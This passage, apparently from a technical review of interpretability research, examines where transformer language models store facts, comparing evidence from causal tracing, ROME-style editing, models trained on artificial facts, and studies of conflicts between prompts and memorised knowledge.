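Hase and colleagues' other tests are more persuasive because they leave more room for differences. They repeated the analysis with paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset, and reached the same conclusion. They also tried fine-tuning and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can edit many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. Besides inserting false facts, they erased true facts in some tests and made the model more confident of them in others. Across these experiments, the layer accounted for 58.5% of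 the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since one would expect the location of a fact to matter most when an edit removes that fact. Causal tracing helped most, though still very little, when the edit had to produce the right answer from a subject corrupted with noise, a task almost identical to tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have accumulated. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They see a difficulty with this idea, because later layers need suitable input, and arbitrarily rearranging a transformer's layers does great damage. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong, since it correctly pointed to the last subject token, where ROME does work better on average. But they think tracing shows which vectors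 carry information about a fact during a run, whereas editing shows which weights one can change to alter the answer. If so, a successful edit is not further evidence for a claim about where a fact is stored.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent language model with neither attention heads nor FFNs. Each of its blocks has one path that mixes information across positions, a second path that controls how much of that information gets through, and an output matrix that writes the result to the residual stream. ROME worked well on any of the three main matrices, over a range of early and middle layers.

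On its own, this result supports Hase and colleagues. If ROME can insert facts into a model without FFNs, its success in transformers is weak evidence that FFNs have a special role in storage. However, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the location of the edit mattered. Edits to the output matrix carried over to paraphrases less well after about layer 43, which fits their experiments on where recall takes place in Mamba. In early layers, edits to the mixing path did worse than edits to the other two matrices, which fits the path's smaller causal effect there. But these results are also averages, so tracing may identify a generally suitable region and still fail to predict the best layer for a particular fact.

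### Changing an answer and changing a fact

An edit is also not evidence about knowledge if it changes only how the model completes certain phrases. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, argue that edits do only this. They first applied the method for finding knowledge neurons to grammar, searching BERT for neurons that determine whether a noun takes "this" and "that" or "these" and "those". One neuron turned up in most searches for the singular words, and another in all searches for the plural ones.

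Suppressing the plural neuron made "these", "those" and other plural words such as "several" less likely before plural nouns. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The suppression rarely changed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong form. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%.

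The method also finds a few influential neurons for grammar, in the same top layers of BERT, so it does not pick out factual knowledge in particular. These neurons usually have too little influence to determine the model's answer.

Their tests of ROME on GPT-2 XL include these examples:

| Edit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Canada becomes Rome | "Rome is the capital of" | Still continues with "Italy" |
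| For a toothache, see a lawyer instead of a dentist | The same sentence with "tooth pain" | Still recommends a dentist |
| "The authors near the taxi drivers" takes "is" instead of "are" | "The pilots near the dancers" | Still takes "are" |

In larger tests too, ROME did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited prompts.

The synonym failure follows from how ROME works. The edit's effect depends on how well the current key matches k\*, which comes from the tokens of "toothache". "Tooth pain" ends in a different token and can give very different neuron activations, so most of the edit does not apply. The other two examples are less damaging. Rome is still the capital of Italy after the first edit, so "Italy" is a reasonable answer. Meng and colleagues had also said that ROME changes a fact in only one direction, so the reverse statement needs its own edit. In the pilots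 example, the edit to one subject left other subjects unchanged, as it is supposed to.

Niu and colleagues argue from these results that FFNs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The tests show that ROME inserts something narrower than what people normally call a fact, but they are weaker evidence about facts the model learned in training. The model may have learned separately how to continue "toothache" and "tooth pain". An edit to one would then miss the other, even though the model had the knowledge in both forms. Niu and colleagues also reject Hase and colleagues' suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to change it. They attribute the edits' failures to the exclusive focus on FFNs.

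Edits also often fail to change what follows from a fact. If an edit changes an athlete's sport, the model should give a new answer when asked which country his sport comes from. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues tested such chains of facts on questions that the models had answered almost perfectly before editing:

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| MEMIT | 38.6% | 18.7% |
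| PMET, a refinement of MEMIT | 37.0% | 20.8% |
| ACE, their own method | 46.5% | 58.2% |

ACE uses Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score to find the FFN layers that contribute most, then edits these along with the earlier layers that activate them. In Qwen3-8B, leaving the two highest-ranked contributing layers out of the edit lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 34.7%. Some forms of localisation may therefore help editing even though causal tracing does not. But leaving out layers also makes the edit smaller, so this test does not show that the chosen layers are better than the same number of other layers.

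By late 2025, researchers could reliably change a model's answer to a direct question. ACE did so in over 99% of cases in both models, but the best of these methods still failed on about half of the questions that depended on the new answer.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

Editing might work in many places because a model has several ways to compute the same answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for these alternatives without changing any weights. They routed the subject's vectors through only some of the layers and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each.

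One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should continue with "German". The search works as follows:

1. Find where processing of the subject can stop. The researchers take the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them into all later layers, so that these layers cannot develop them further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point, which is layer 9 in this example.
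2. Run the same prompt with a different subject, "Bill Gates", and save the activations. The answer to this prompt is "English".
3. Skip as many layers as possible. The researchers feed Merkel's original embeddings directly into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with the activations for Gates. If the jump goes to layer 5, the model answers "English", so it has skipped something it needed. If the jump goes to layer 4, the model still answers "German".
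4. Repeat from the output of layer 4. The next jump reaches layer 8. The search continues until further processing of the subject is unnecessary.

The layers where the jumps land form what Hochman and colleagues call a minimal path. Using the saved activations for Gates matters because the skipped layers also pass information to later words. If the model still answers "German", the information behind that answer cannot have come from the skipped layers.

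To look for an alternative path, they ran the same search without the end point from the first step, so that it could continue into deeper layers. These are the averages, with the embedding counted as one step:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
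| Steps in the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the second path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For most facts, the subject has to pass through several layers. This fits the athlete study, in which five FFNs together mapped names to sports. The first paths are less scattered than the paper's title suggests, at least in Llama, where two-thirds of them skip no layers. The second paths jump much further, over 6 layers on average in Llama and 10 in Qwen.

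For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the early part of the first path to the later part of the second also gave the right answer.

When the researchers passed on only the final vector of the first path and replaced all earlier ones with those for the other subject, Llama no longer gave the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. Later words in the prompt therefore often use earlier versions of the subject's vectors as well as the final one, which makes it hard to identify a single layer at which the model has retrieved the fact.

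Hochman and colleagues think their results may explain the mismatch that Hase's group found. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can change the answer by interfering with any of them, whether or not the edited layer stores the fact. This is plausible, but they did not edit any facts to test it. The second path might also make facts harder to delete, because removing a fact from one path might leave the other intact. An inserted answer does not have this problem if it is strong enough to outweigh both paths.

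Hochman and colleagues forced the subject's vectors through unusual routes and found that the later layers could still produce the answer. They note, however, that this second path may play no part in a normal run, and that the layers may only have kept the ability as a leftover from training. Self-repair, by contrast, happens without any rerouting.

The position of the second path also depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the same subject's earlier vectors instead of another subject's, the number of steps hardly changed, but the path in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The search always takes the longest jump that works, so there may be more paths than it found.

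Each step is a whole layer, including its attention heads and its FFN. A layer may be necessary because its FFN supplies the language, because its heads combine "Angela" with "Merkel", or because it converts the vector into a form that later layers can use. The experiment shows that recall is spread over several layers, but it does not separate the contribution of the FFNs from that of the heads.

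## What models trained on artificial facts show about storage

When an experiment identifies certain layers of GPT-J or Llama as the place where a fact is stored, researchers have no known answer to check the result against. Nobody knows how often the training text mentioned the Space Needle, or whether the model could infer "Seattle" from something else it had learned. Researchers avoid both problems by training their own models on artificial facts. They know which facts the model saw and how often, and because the facts are random, the model can only get them right from memory. They can also retrain the same model with smaller FFNs, or with none, which would be far too expensive for a large model.

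### Old FFN weights beside new attention weights

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The model reads the first bits of a sequence and predicts the next one. Some sequences appeared far more often than others, as some words do in ordinary text.

The researchers' main test of storage used models with a single attention layer followed by an FFN. They trained the models for 40,000 steps on one set of sequences, then for another 40,000 on an entirely new set, by which time the models had forgotten the first. The researchers then combined the FFN weights from before the switch with the newer attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the forgotten sequences with above-chance accuracy, so the old FFN weights must have stored at least some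 of the information about them.

"Above chance" covers a wide range, though. Guessing gets half of all random bits right, so accuracies of 55% and 95% would both count. Nguyen and colleagues show the result only in a plot, without giving the number. If the hybrid did worse than the original model, part of the memory may have been in the old attention weights, or the old FFN may have held everything but received its input in a slightly changed form. Testing the reverse hybrid, with old attention and a new FFN, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

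In a second experiment, the researchers gave a model 1,000 sequences it had never trained on, and trained simple classifiers to identify each sequence from the attention or FFN outputs. Classifiers using attention outputs were right over 80% of the time, while those using FFN outputs stayed well below 50% and got worse as the model's training went on. This shows that attention passes on a description of the context, and that the FFN turns this into a prediction of the next bit and drops much of the rest. The test does not measure storage, because the sequences were new to the model.

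The description may be reusable because many heads had learned to attend to fixed positions, whichever sequence they were reading. That would also explain why models memorised the second set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues also froze the attention weights at various points in training and let only the FFN learn new sequences. The more clearly the attention outputs distinguished sequences, the better the FFN learned them.

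### A memory made of outer products

An associative memory is a simple mathematical model of how one matrix can hold many facts. Rank-one editing already treats an FFN's output matrix as a memory of this kind. To store a key vector k with a value vector v, one adds their outer product kᵀv to the matrix. This is a table with every entry of k multiplied by every entry of v. With F facts,

M = k₁ᵀv₁ + k₂ᵀv₂ + … + k_Fᵀv_F

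To look up a fact, one multiplies its key by the matrix:

kM = (k · k₁)v₁ + (k · k₂)v₂ + … + (k · k_F)v_F

The output contains every stored value, weighted by how similar its key is to the one being looked up.

In an invented example, the Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Louvre (0, 1) and the Colosseum (0.6, 0.8). The values have one entry per city, so Seattle is (1, 0, 0), Paris is (0, 1, 0) and Rome is (0, 0, 1). The matrix M then has the rows (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.8), and the lookups give these scores:

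| Key | Seattle | Paris | Rome | Lead of the right city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Louvre | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Colosseum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The right city always scores highest, but Rome scores 0.6 for the Space Needle because the Colosseum's key partly matches the Space Needle's. This interference is unavoidable here because three two-dimensional keys cannot all be at right angles to one another.

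Interference between facts is small when the vectors are long and random. Two random unit vectors of length d typically have a dot product of around 1/√d. If the values are random too, each unrelated fact changes a wrong answer's score by the product of two such numbers, or about 1/d. These changes have random signs, so F of them add up to about √F/d, which stays small as long as F is well below d². A matrix with d = 1,000 can therefore hold far more than the 1,000 facts that would fit if all the keys had to be at right angles to one another.

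Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of facts a single d × d matrix can store grows in proportion to its d² parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires that no two keys share an answer. Otherwise, the matrix's capacity may be as low as d. They also proved that the capacity of an FFN grows in proportion to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

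### A constructed FFN and its safety margin

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe for writing facts directly into a gated FFN, without training. Each neuron gets two random input vectors, a and g, and its activation is the product (x · a)(x · g). The neuron's FFN value is then a sum over all facts, in which each fact's value vector is multiplied by the neuron's activation on that fact's key. Apart from a constant factor, the whole layer computes approximately

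(x · k₁)²v₁ + (x · k₂)²v₂ + … + (x · k_F)²v_F

This is the same memory as before, except that it squares the similarities. In the example, Rome's score on the Space Needle falls from 0.6 to 0.36.

They call the right answer's lead over a competitor the margin. For random keys and values, a layer with N neurons has a smallest margin of at least

1 − C √(F log F / (N d))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself, and the rest is interference. Quadrupling the number of neurons halves the interference. For the margin to be positive, the number of parameters W, which is proportional to N × d, has to grow like F log F. Put the other way round, W parameters can store on the order of W/log W facts. No other design can improve on this by more than a constant factor if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. Picking one answer out of a million takes about 20 bits, so a million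 such facts need about 20 million bits however one stores them.

A positive margin is enough for a correct answer if the FFN receives exactly the right key. In a transformer, though, the key comes from attention, which mixes in information from other words. Suppose attention in the example delivers (0.4, 0.9) for the Louvre instead of (0, 1). Paris then scores 0.9 and Rome 0.96, so the model answers Rome even though the FFN stores the right city.

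Garcia and colleagues tested this by hiding a key among irrelevant tokens. They froze a trained attention layer and placed FFNs of increasing width after it. The narrower FFNs already stored every fact correctly, but the full model answered reliably only once the smallest margin was clearly above zero. The noise from attention also grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. Counting the facts an FFN can store therefore overstates how many the model can use.

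The recipe has the right growth rate, but it doesn't describe trained FFNs. The best version needed about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an FFN trained by gradient descent on the same number of facts. Garcia and colleagues also prove that any FFN can be rewritten as a memory of this kind after rescaling its activations. Under mild conditions, this algebraic identity holds whatever the layer has learned, so it isn't evidence that FFNs store facts.

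In one experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer model on sentences about books and authors, with a frozen FFN that already held the facts. They then replaced this FFN with one that stored new authors for 10% of the books. This gave an editing score, which combines success on edited facts, paraphrases and unedited facts, of 0.999, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. The result shows that an FFN can serve as a replaceable fact store. But because the model had to learn to use an FFN that was filled in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such a store.

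### Facts stored in attention weights

*The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists storage in FFNs and storage in attention as separate hypotheses. In controlled models, either component can store facts.

Nichani and colleagues studied an artificial task in which each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token, scattered among noise tokens. They proved that a single layer can answer perfectly in two ways. In the first, attention picks out the subject and the relation, and an FFN maps the pair to the answer. In the second, the layer has no FFN, and the attention heads' value and output matrices store the facts.

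The version without an FFN adds up scores for each possible answer. The matrices map the Space Needle to a mixture of all its attributes, including its city and its opening year. They map "located in" to a mixture of all possible cities. Only "Seattle" is in both mixtures, so it gets the highest score. Chughtai and colleagues found much the same pattern of subject heads and relation heads in Pythia-2.8B. The proof assumes that each answer belongs to only one relation, since otherwise two attributes of the same subject could tie.

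According to the paper's abstract, the number of attention parameters required grows in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires the model's width to be at least about as large as the number of relations and the number of possible answers per relation, because each mixture has to keep that many answers apart. With 1,000 subjects and 10 relations with 500 possible answers each, there are 10,000 facts, but this construction needs a width of about 500 and around 505,000 attention parameters, or 50 per fact, before constants and logarithms. It uses parameters efficiently only when there are at least as many relations as answers per relation. The FFN construction does not have this problem, though it still needs enough attention to find the subject and the relation.

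In the main experiments, trained models of many shapes stored a number of facts proportional to their total parameter count. On a set of 1,024 facts, attention parameters could replace FFN parameters with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as the model had enough attention parameters to begin with. Those facts had 32 relations with only 8 possible answers each, which favours attention.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) ran a larger test with more realistic text. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, and trained models on short biographies of them. The facts about each person, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information. Partial knowledge also counts towards the total stored. A model that is certain of the right university out of 300 has stored 8.2 bits, and one that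 gives the right university a probability of one half has stored 7.2.

A slightly modernised GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter when it had seen each fact 1,000 times, whatever its depth or width. No model exceeded 2.3. The researchers then shrank or removed the FFNs:

| FFNs | Each fact seen 1,000 times | Each fact seen 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | About 2 bits per parameter | About 1 bit per parameter |
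| A quarter of the size | Same | Almost the same |
| None | Same | Lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

Attention can therefore store about as many facts per parameter as FFNs if training is long enough. But in the classic layout, FFNs hold two-thirds of the parameters in the layers, so a model of the same depth and width without them stores only about a third as much. Most of the facts in a complete model filled to capacity must still depend on the FFNs.

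In mixture-of-experts models, the evidence favors feed-forward layers more strongly. With 32 experts per layer, the capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than in the standard model. Attention had just 6% of the parameters in these layers. Unless attention stored many times more per parameter than in any other model tested, nearly all the facts were in the experts.

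Allen-Zhu and Li also report that in models near capacity, removing the last of L layers can destroy much more than 1/L of the knowledge, though their paper omits the details of this experiment. The result fits the finding of Hochman and colleagues that most facts have to pass through several layers, and it means that counting parameters shows only roughly where a fact is stored.

Other studies give estimates that differ from 2 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for their binary sequences, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 for GPT-style models. These studies used different data and different definitions of memorisation. Nguyen's group counts a sequence only when the model gets 90% of its bits right.

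### Word associations and the use of context

Attention can store facts, but FFNs seem to do much of the storing, possibly because they learn associations faster. This would explain why leaving out the FFNs in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment mattered only when training was short. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the difference in learning speed.

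A prompt such as "John gave a book to" has two kinds of reasonable continuation. The word "the" often follows "to" whatever came before, while a name such as "Mary" is likely only if the context mentions her. An artificial task isolates the two. Whenever a certain trigger token appears, the next token is, with equal probability, either a target that changes from text to text or a generic token that is always the same. To predict the target, a model must look back at what followed the trigger earlier, as an induction head does, but it can predict the generic token from the trigger alone.

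A trained two-layer model predicted the generic token about half the time, as it should. When the researchers removed the second FFN, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second FFN had learned the association between trigger and generic token, and attention had learned to find the target. Removing the first FFN instead made the model favour the generic token, so the result for the second FFN does not show that FFNs in general only learn word associations. The division of roles also depended on the model's design, since removing either FFN helped when the second was a plain linear layer.

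The explanation concerns the first step of training in a simplified model with one attention layer and one linear FFN. At the last position, the FFN always receives the trigger, and half the time the right answer is the generic token, so nearly every batch pushes the FFN in the same direction. Attention begins with equal weights on all positions, so its value matrix receives an average of the whole text, in which the trigger is one token among many. With a vocabulary of N tokens, the useful part of the value matrix's first update is about N times smaller than the FFN's, and random differences between examples can obscure it. Chen and colleagues prove that the FFN can learn the association from a number of examples that hardly depends on N. For attention, their bounds guarantee this only with a number of examples proportional to N.

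Once the FFN predicts the generic token, the next updates push attention towards the targets and away from the generic token. This second proof relies on the generic token being rarer in the text than other tokens. Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if the generic token were more common, and "the" is one of the most common words in English.

When the model was trained without FFNs, its value matrix learned both the generic association and the use of context. Attention evidently learns simple associations when no other component learns them faster. It may also learn the simplest ones first. Nichani and colleagues found that an attention-only model went through a stage in training when its answers depended only on the relation. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a random country's capital.

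Chen and colleagues looked for the same division in Pythia-1B. They did not remove whole FFNs, but replaced one weight matrix in a single late FFN with a much simpler approximation that kept around 1% of its independent directions. For "Madrid is located in", this changed the probabilities as follows:

| Next word | Original model | Simplified matrix |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |

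On 100 sentences of the indirect object task, the right name went from being 2.3 times as probable as "the" to 12.3 times as probable. The order of learning also matched that of the small models. Pythia began to predict "the" after about 10 training steps, but could do the indirect object task only after about 2,000.

These are favourable cases, because the researchers searched for the layer and degree of simplification that worked best on each task. The original model's "the" was not a mistake, since it continued with "the north of Spain". On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, simplifying one FFN matrix raised the accuracy of the small model Phi-3 from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt. With the standard eight examples, it made no real difference to Phi-3 and lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.0% to 53.8%.

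Chen and colleagues count factual recall as a use of context, because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". That does not make the Madrid example evidence that attention stores facts. The link between Madrid and Spain must still be somewhere in the weights. Changing one late FFN did not remove it, and it could well be in earlier FFNs, where causal tracing finds its strongest effects.

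### From small models to large ones

The proofs that attention can store facts carry over best to large models, because they concern what a component can do, and large models have the same components. The experiments on which component stores the facts are harder to transfer. In a one-layer model, attention always comes before the FFN, so no head can read what an FFN has written. This rules out the route that Geva and colleagues describe, in which early FFNs add attributes at "Needle" and later heads fetch the right one. Nguyen's swap and Garcia's constructions therefore test only a lookup at the last position. Nichani and colleagues leave open whether larger models use similar memories.

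Training data also differ. Random bits and invented biographies only have to be memorised, whereas a model trained on ordinary text must also learn grammar and patterns that apply to many facts at once. Nguyen and colleagues don't know whether this extra learning would speed up or slow down memorisation. Real facts also vary in how often they appear. If Allen-Zhu and Li's results hold at scale, attention could store the most frequent facts as well as FFNs do, while rarer ones would depend more on FFNs.

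The largest models in these experiments had about half a billion parameters, and the experiments measured capacity by training models on about as many facts as they could hold. In gpt-oss-120b, the FFN experts have about 120 times as many parameters as attention. If that model were similarly close to capacity, nearly all the facts it stores would have to be in its FFNs, but nobody has measured how close it is.

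## What happens when the prompt contradicts learned knowledge

Suppose a prompt contains the false sentence "The Space Needle is in Paris" and continues with "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model can answer "Paris" by copying the word from the prompt, or "Seattle" from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. Because the two sources favor different tokens, researchers can tell them apart. If the first sentence were true, both sources would raise the logit of "Seattle".

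Direct logit attribution can then show which answer each component favours. A component can favour "Seattle" by raising its logit or by lowering the logit of "Paris", but only raising "Seattle" requires knowledge about the Space Needle.

### A head that favours memorised capitals

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts containing a false capital followed by a question about the real one, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Pairing 248 countries with every wrong capital gave 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital for 26% of them and the memorised one for 43%. It relied on memory more often when the country or the false capital was common in its training text. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied on memory more.

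The researchers then looked for heads that consistently favoured one of the two answers. They chose one memory head and one in-context head, and multiplied each head's value vectors by a constant. When they multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital 86.2% of the time and the memorised one 4%. This is a stronger intervention than removing the head, because a head that had added 2 to the logit of "Warsaw" would now subtract 1.4. The experiment shows that one head can control the answer, but it exaggerates how much the answer normally depends on that head.

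Strengthening the memory head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of memorised answers only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough because FFNs also store facts. The head also seems to specialise in geography. Its OV circuit mostly promotes geographical words. When the researchers applied the same factor to CounterFact prompts, which cover many subjects, both the false and the memorised answers became rarer.

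### Copying and suppression in GPT-2 Small

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) tested a wider range of facts, using 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It included only facts that the model completed correctly without the false sentence. GPT-2 Small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B did so in about 70%. These prompts strongly encourage copying because they repeat a sentence almost word for word, and induction heads continue repeated patterns.

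The researchers used the logit lens and found the two answers at different positions in the early layers. The true answer, "Apple", was most visible at the subject, where the first FFN raised its average logit from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second sentence. The false answer was most visible at the word "Google". At the last position, both logits rose through the layers to around 15, and the logit for "Google" began to exceed the one for "Apple" after the fifth layer.

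Attention contributed more than FFNs to the false answer's lead over the true one in nearly every layer. In GPT-2 Small, the later FFNs also tended to favour the false answer, though less than attention did. In Pythia-6.9B, the FFNs in the last layers favoured the true answer. These figures count only direct contributions, so they leave out the effect of the FFN that raised "Apple" at the subject. Comparing two company names also cancels out the effect of any FFN that promotes companies in general.

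The main heads that favoured "Google" included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the three name movers of the indirect object task. Two heads strongly favoured "Apple", the copy-suppressing head L10H7 and L11H10. Together they made up 70% of the contributions from heads that favoured "Apple". Yet they attended mainly to "Google" and gave "Apple" less support than the average head in their layers. They favoured "Apple" by lowering the logit of "Google", which requires no knowledge of who developed the iPhone.

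Removing both heads from GPT-2 Small cut the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied each head's attention weight from the last position to the false answer by 5, and did the same for three heads in Pythia-6.9B. The true answer then beat the false one in about 50% of cases in both models, up from 4% in GPT-2 Small and 30% in Pythia.

The researchers describe this as strengthening factual recall, but they count a success whenever "Apple" scores higher than "Google", so lowering the score for "Google" is enough. The change is also unnatural because they applied the factor after the softmax and left the other weights alone. A weight of 0.3 became 1.5, although a head's weights normally sum to 1.

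The division between heads may be less clear in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Detecting answers that depart from retrieved documents

The same conflict matters for systems that search for documents and add them to the prompt. Even when the documents are correct, the model may give an answer that contradicts them or that they don't support. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such answers from the model's internal activations in *ReDeEP*. They assumed that attention heads copy from the documents and FFNs add knowledge learned in training.

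They compute two scores for each word of the answer:

- The context score belongs to a head. It takes the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most, averages their last-layer vectors, and measures the cosine similarity between this average and the last-layer vector of the new word.
- The knowledge score belongs to an FFN. It reads the residual stream through the logit lens before and after the FFN and measures how much the probabilities change.

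A weighted combination then estimates the risk of an unfaithful answer:

risk = a × (sum of knowledge scores) − b × (sum of context scores)

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones, while late FFNs had higher knowledge scores on the unfaithful ones. Still, in 77.5% of the unfaithful cases examined, the heads had attended to the right part of the document. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model often loses this information later, and suggest that copy-suppressing heads may be one reason.

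They compared their method with 16 others. Some use another language model to check the answer, and others train a classifier on internal activations. The table shows results on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people checked. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For their method, the table uses the version that scores individual tokens.

| Model | Knowledge score alone | Context score alone | Both | Best other method |
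|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.709 |

Most of the detection came from the context score, and adding the knowledge score improved the result by only 0.009 to 0.019. Combining the scores helped more in a second version, which compares passages instead of tokens. Its largest lead was on another dataset, Dolly, where it reached 0.842 with Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.721 for the best other method.

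The detector works fairly well, but this is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The knowledge score measures how much an FFN changes the prediction, whatever the reason, so an FFN that strengthens a word copied from the document would also score high. The researchers also chose the number of heads and layers separately for each model and dataset. For the Llama-3-8B result in the table, they used 3 heads and 30 of the 32 FFNs, so the method didn't single out a small group of FFNs that store knowledge.

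Sun and colleagues also tested the components by replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with noise and multiplying the output of 5 selected FFNs by ten. Each change reduced the probability of faithful answers more than the same change to nearby components did. Because these disruptions are large, they show that faithful answers are sensitive to these components, but not that the components normally cause unfaithful ones. A gentler intervention strengthens copying heads and weakens FFNs only when the estimated risk is high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers truthful more often than the original model's.

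### Choosing words by the effect of removing FFNs

Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use FFNs to reduce factual errors when the model answers from memory, without any documents. Their method, DESCAPE, starts from an ablation experiment on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that a model answers correctly, they set the outputs of seven consecutive FFNs to zero and measure

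signal = log p(answer, intact model) − log p(answer, FFNs removed)

They tried five overlapping spans, starting at layer 8. The largest effect came from layers 12–18 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and from layers 20–26 in Mistral-7B. In an additional test, for which they don't name the model, they compared FFNs with attention:

| Removed component | Signal for the answer | Difference between factual and function words |
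|---|---|---|
| FFNs | 9.588 | 9.851 |
| Attention | 3.859 | 7.055 |
| Both | 8.437 | 9.815 |

Removing the FFNs lowered the answer's log probability by 9.588, making the answer about 15,000 times less probable. Removing attention lowered it by 3.859, or about 47 times. Removing both lowered it by 8.437, slightly less than removing the FFNs alone. The interaction between the two components is therefore 8.437 − 9.588 − 3.859 = −5.01. A negative value would be expected if recall needs both components, but it could also arise because skipping whole layers leaves the residual stream in a more normal state than removing only half of each layer.

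So the answer depends more on FFNs than on attention in these layers, but attention matters too. The gap between them is smaller in the last column, which compares the effect on factual words with the effect on function words such as "the". Because the test zeroes seven layers of FFNs at once, it may partly measure general damage to the model.

Ryu and colleagues found that the signal is high for factual words, but that incorrect words more often have an extremely high signal. DESCAPE therefore gives a candidate word a bonus if its signal is between 0.5 and 3, and a penalty if it is above 3. Running the model twice for every word would be slow, so a small network estimates the signal from a single run. With this network, generation is only 10% slower than always choosing the most probable word.

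DESCAPE had mixed results against seven other methods of generating text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it had the best combined score for truthful and informative answers on all three models. It raised Llama's score from 44.4% to 48.5%, while the next-best method scored 46.6%, but its lead on Mistral and Qwen was only 0.1 points. On FActScore, which checks individual claims in biographies, Llama's score rose from 47.1 to 67.2, while the other two models gained less than one point. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1% to 1.8%, partly because its answers were longer.

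The method's gains may not come from measuring the FFNs' effect accurately. When the researchers replaced the estimate with the real ablation signal, TruthfulQA scores fell slightly on all three models, from 48.5%, 43.4% and 42.2% to 46.7%, 43.3% and 41.0%. If accurate measurement explained the gains, the real signal should have done at least as well as the estimate. The small network may have learned something else that is useful for choosing words.

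### Heads for context and heads for memory

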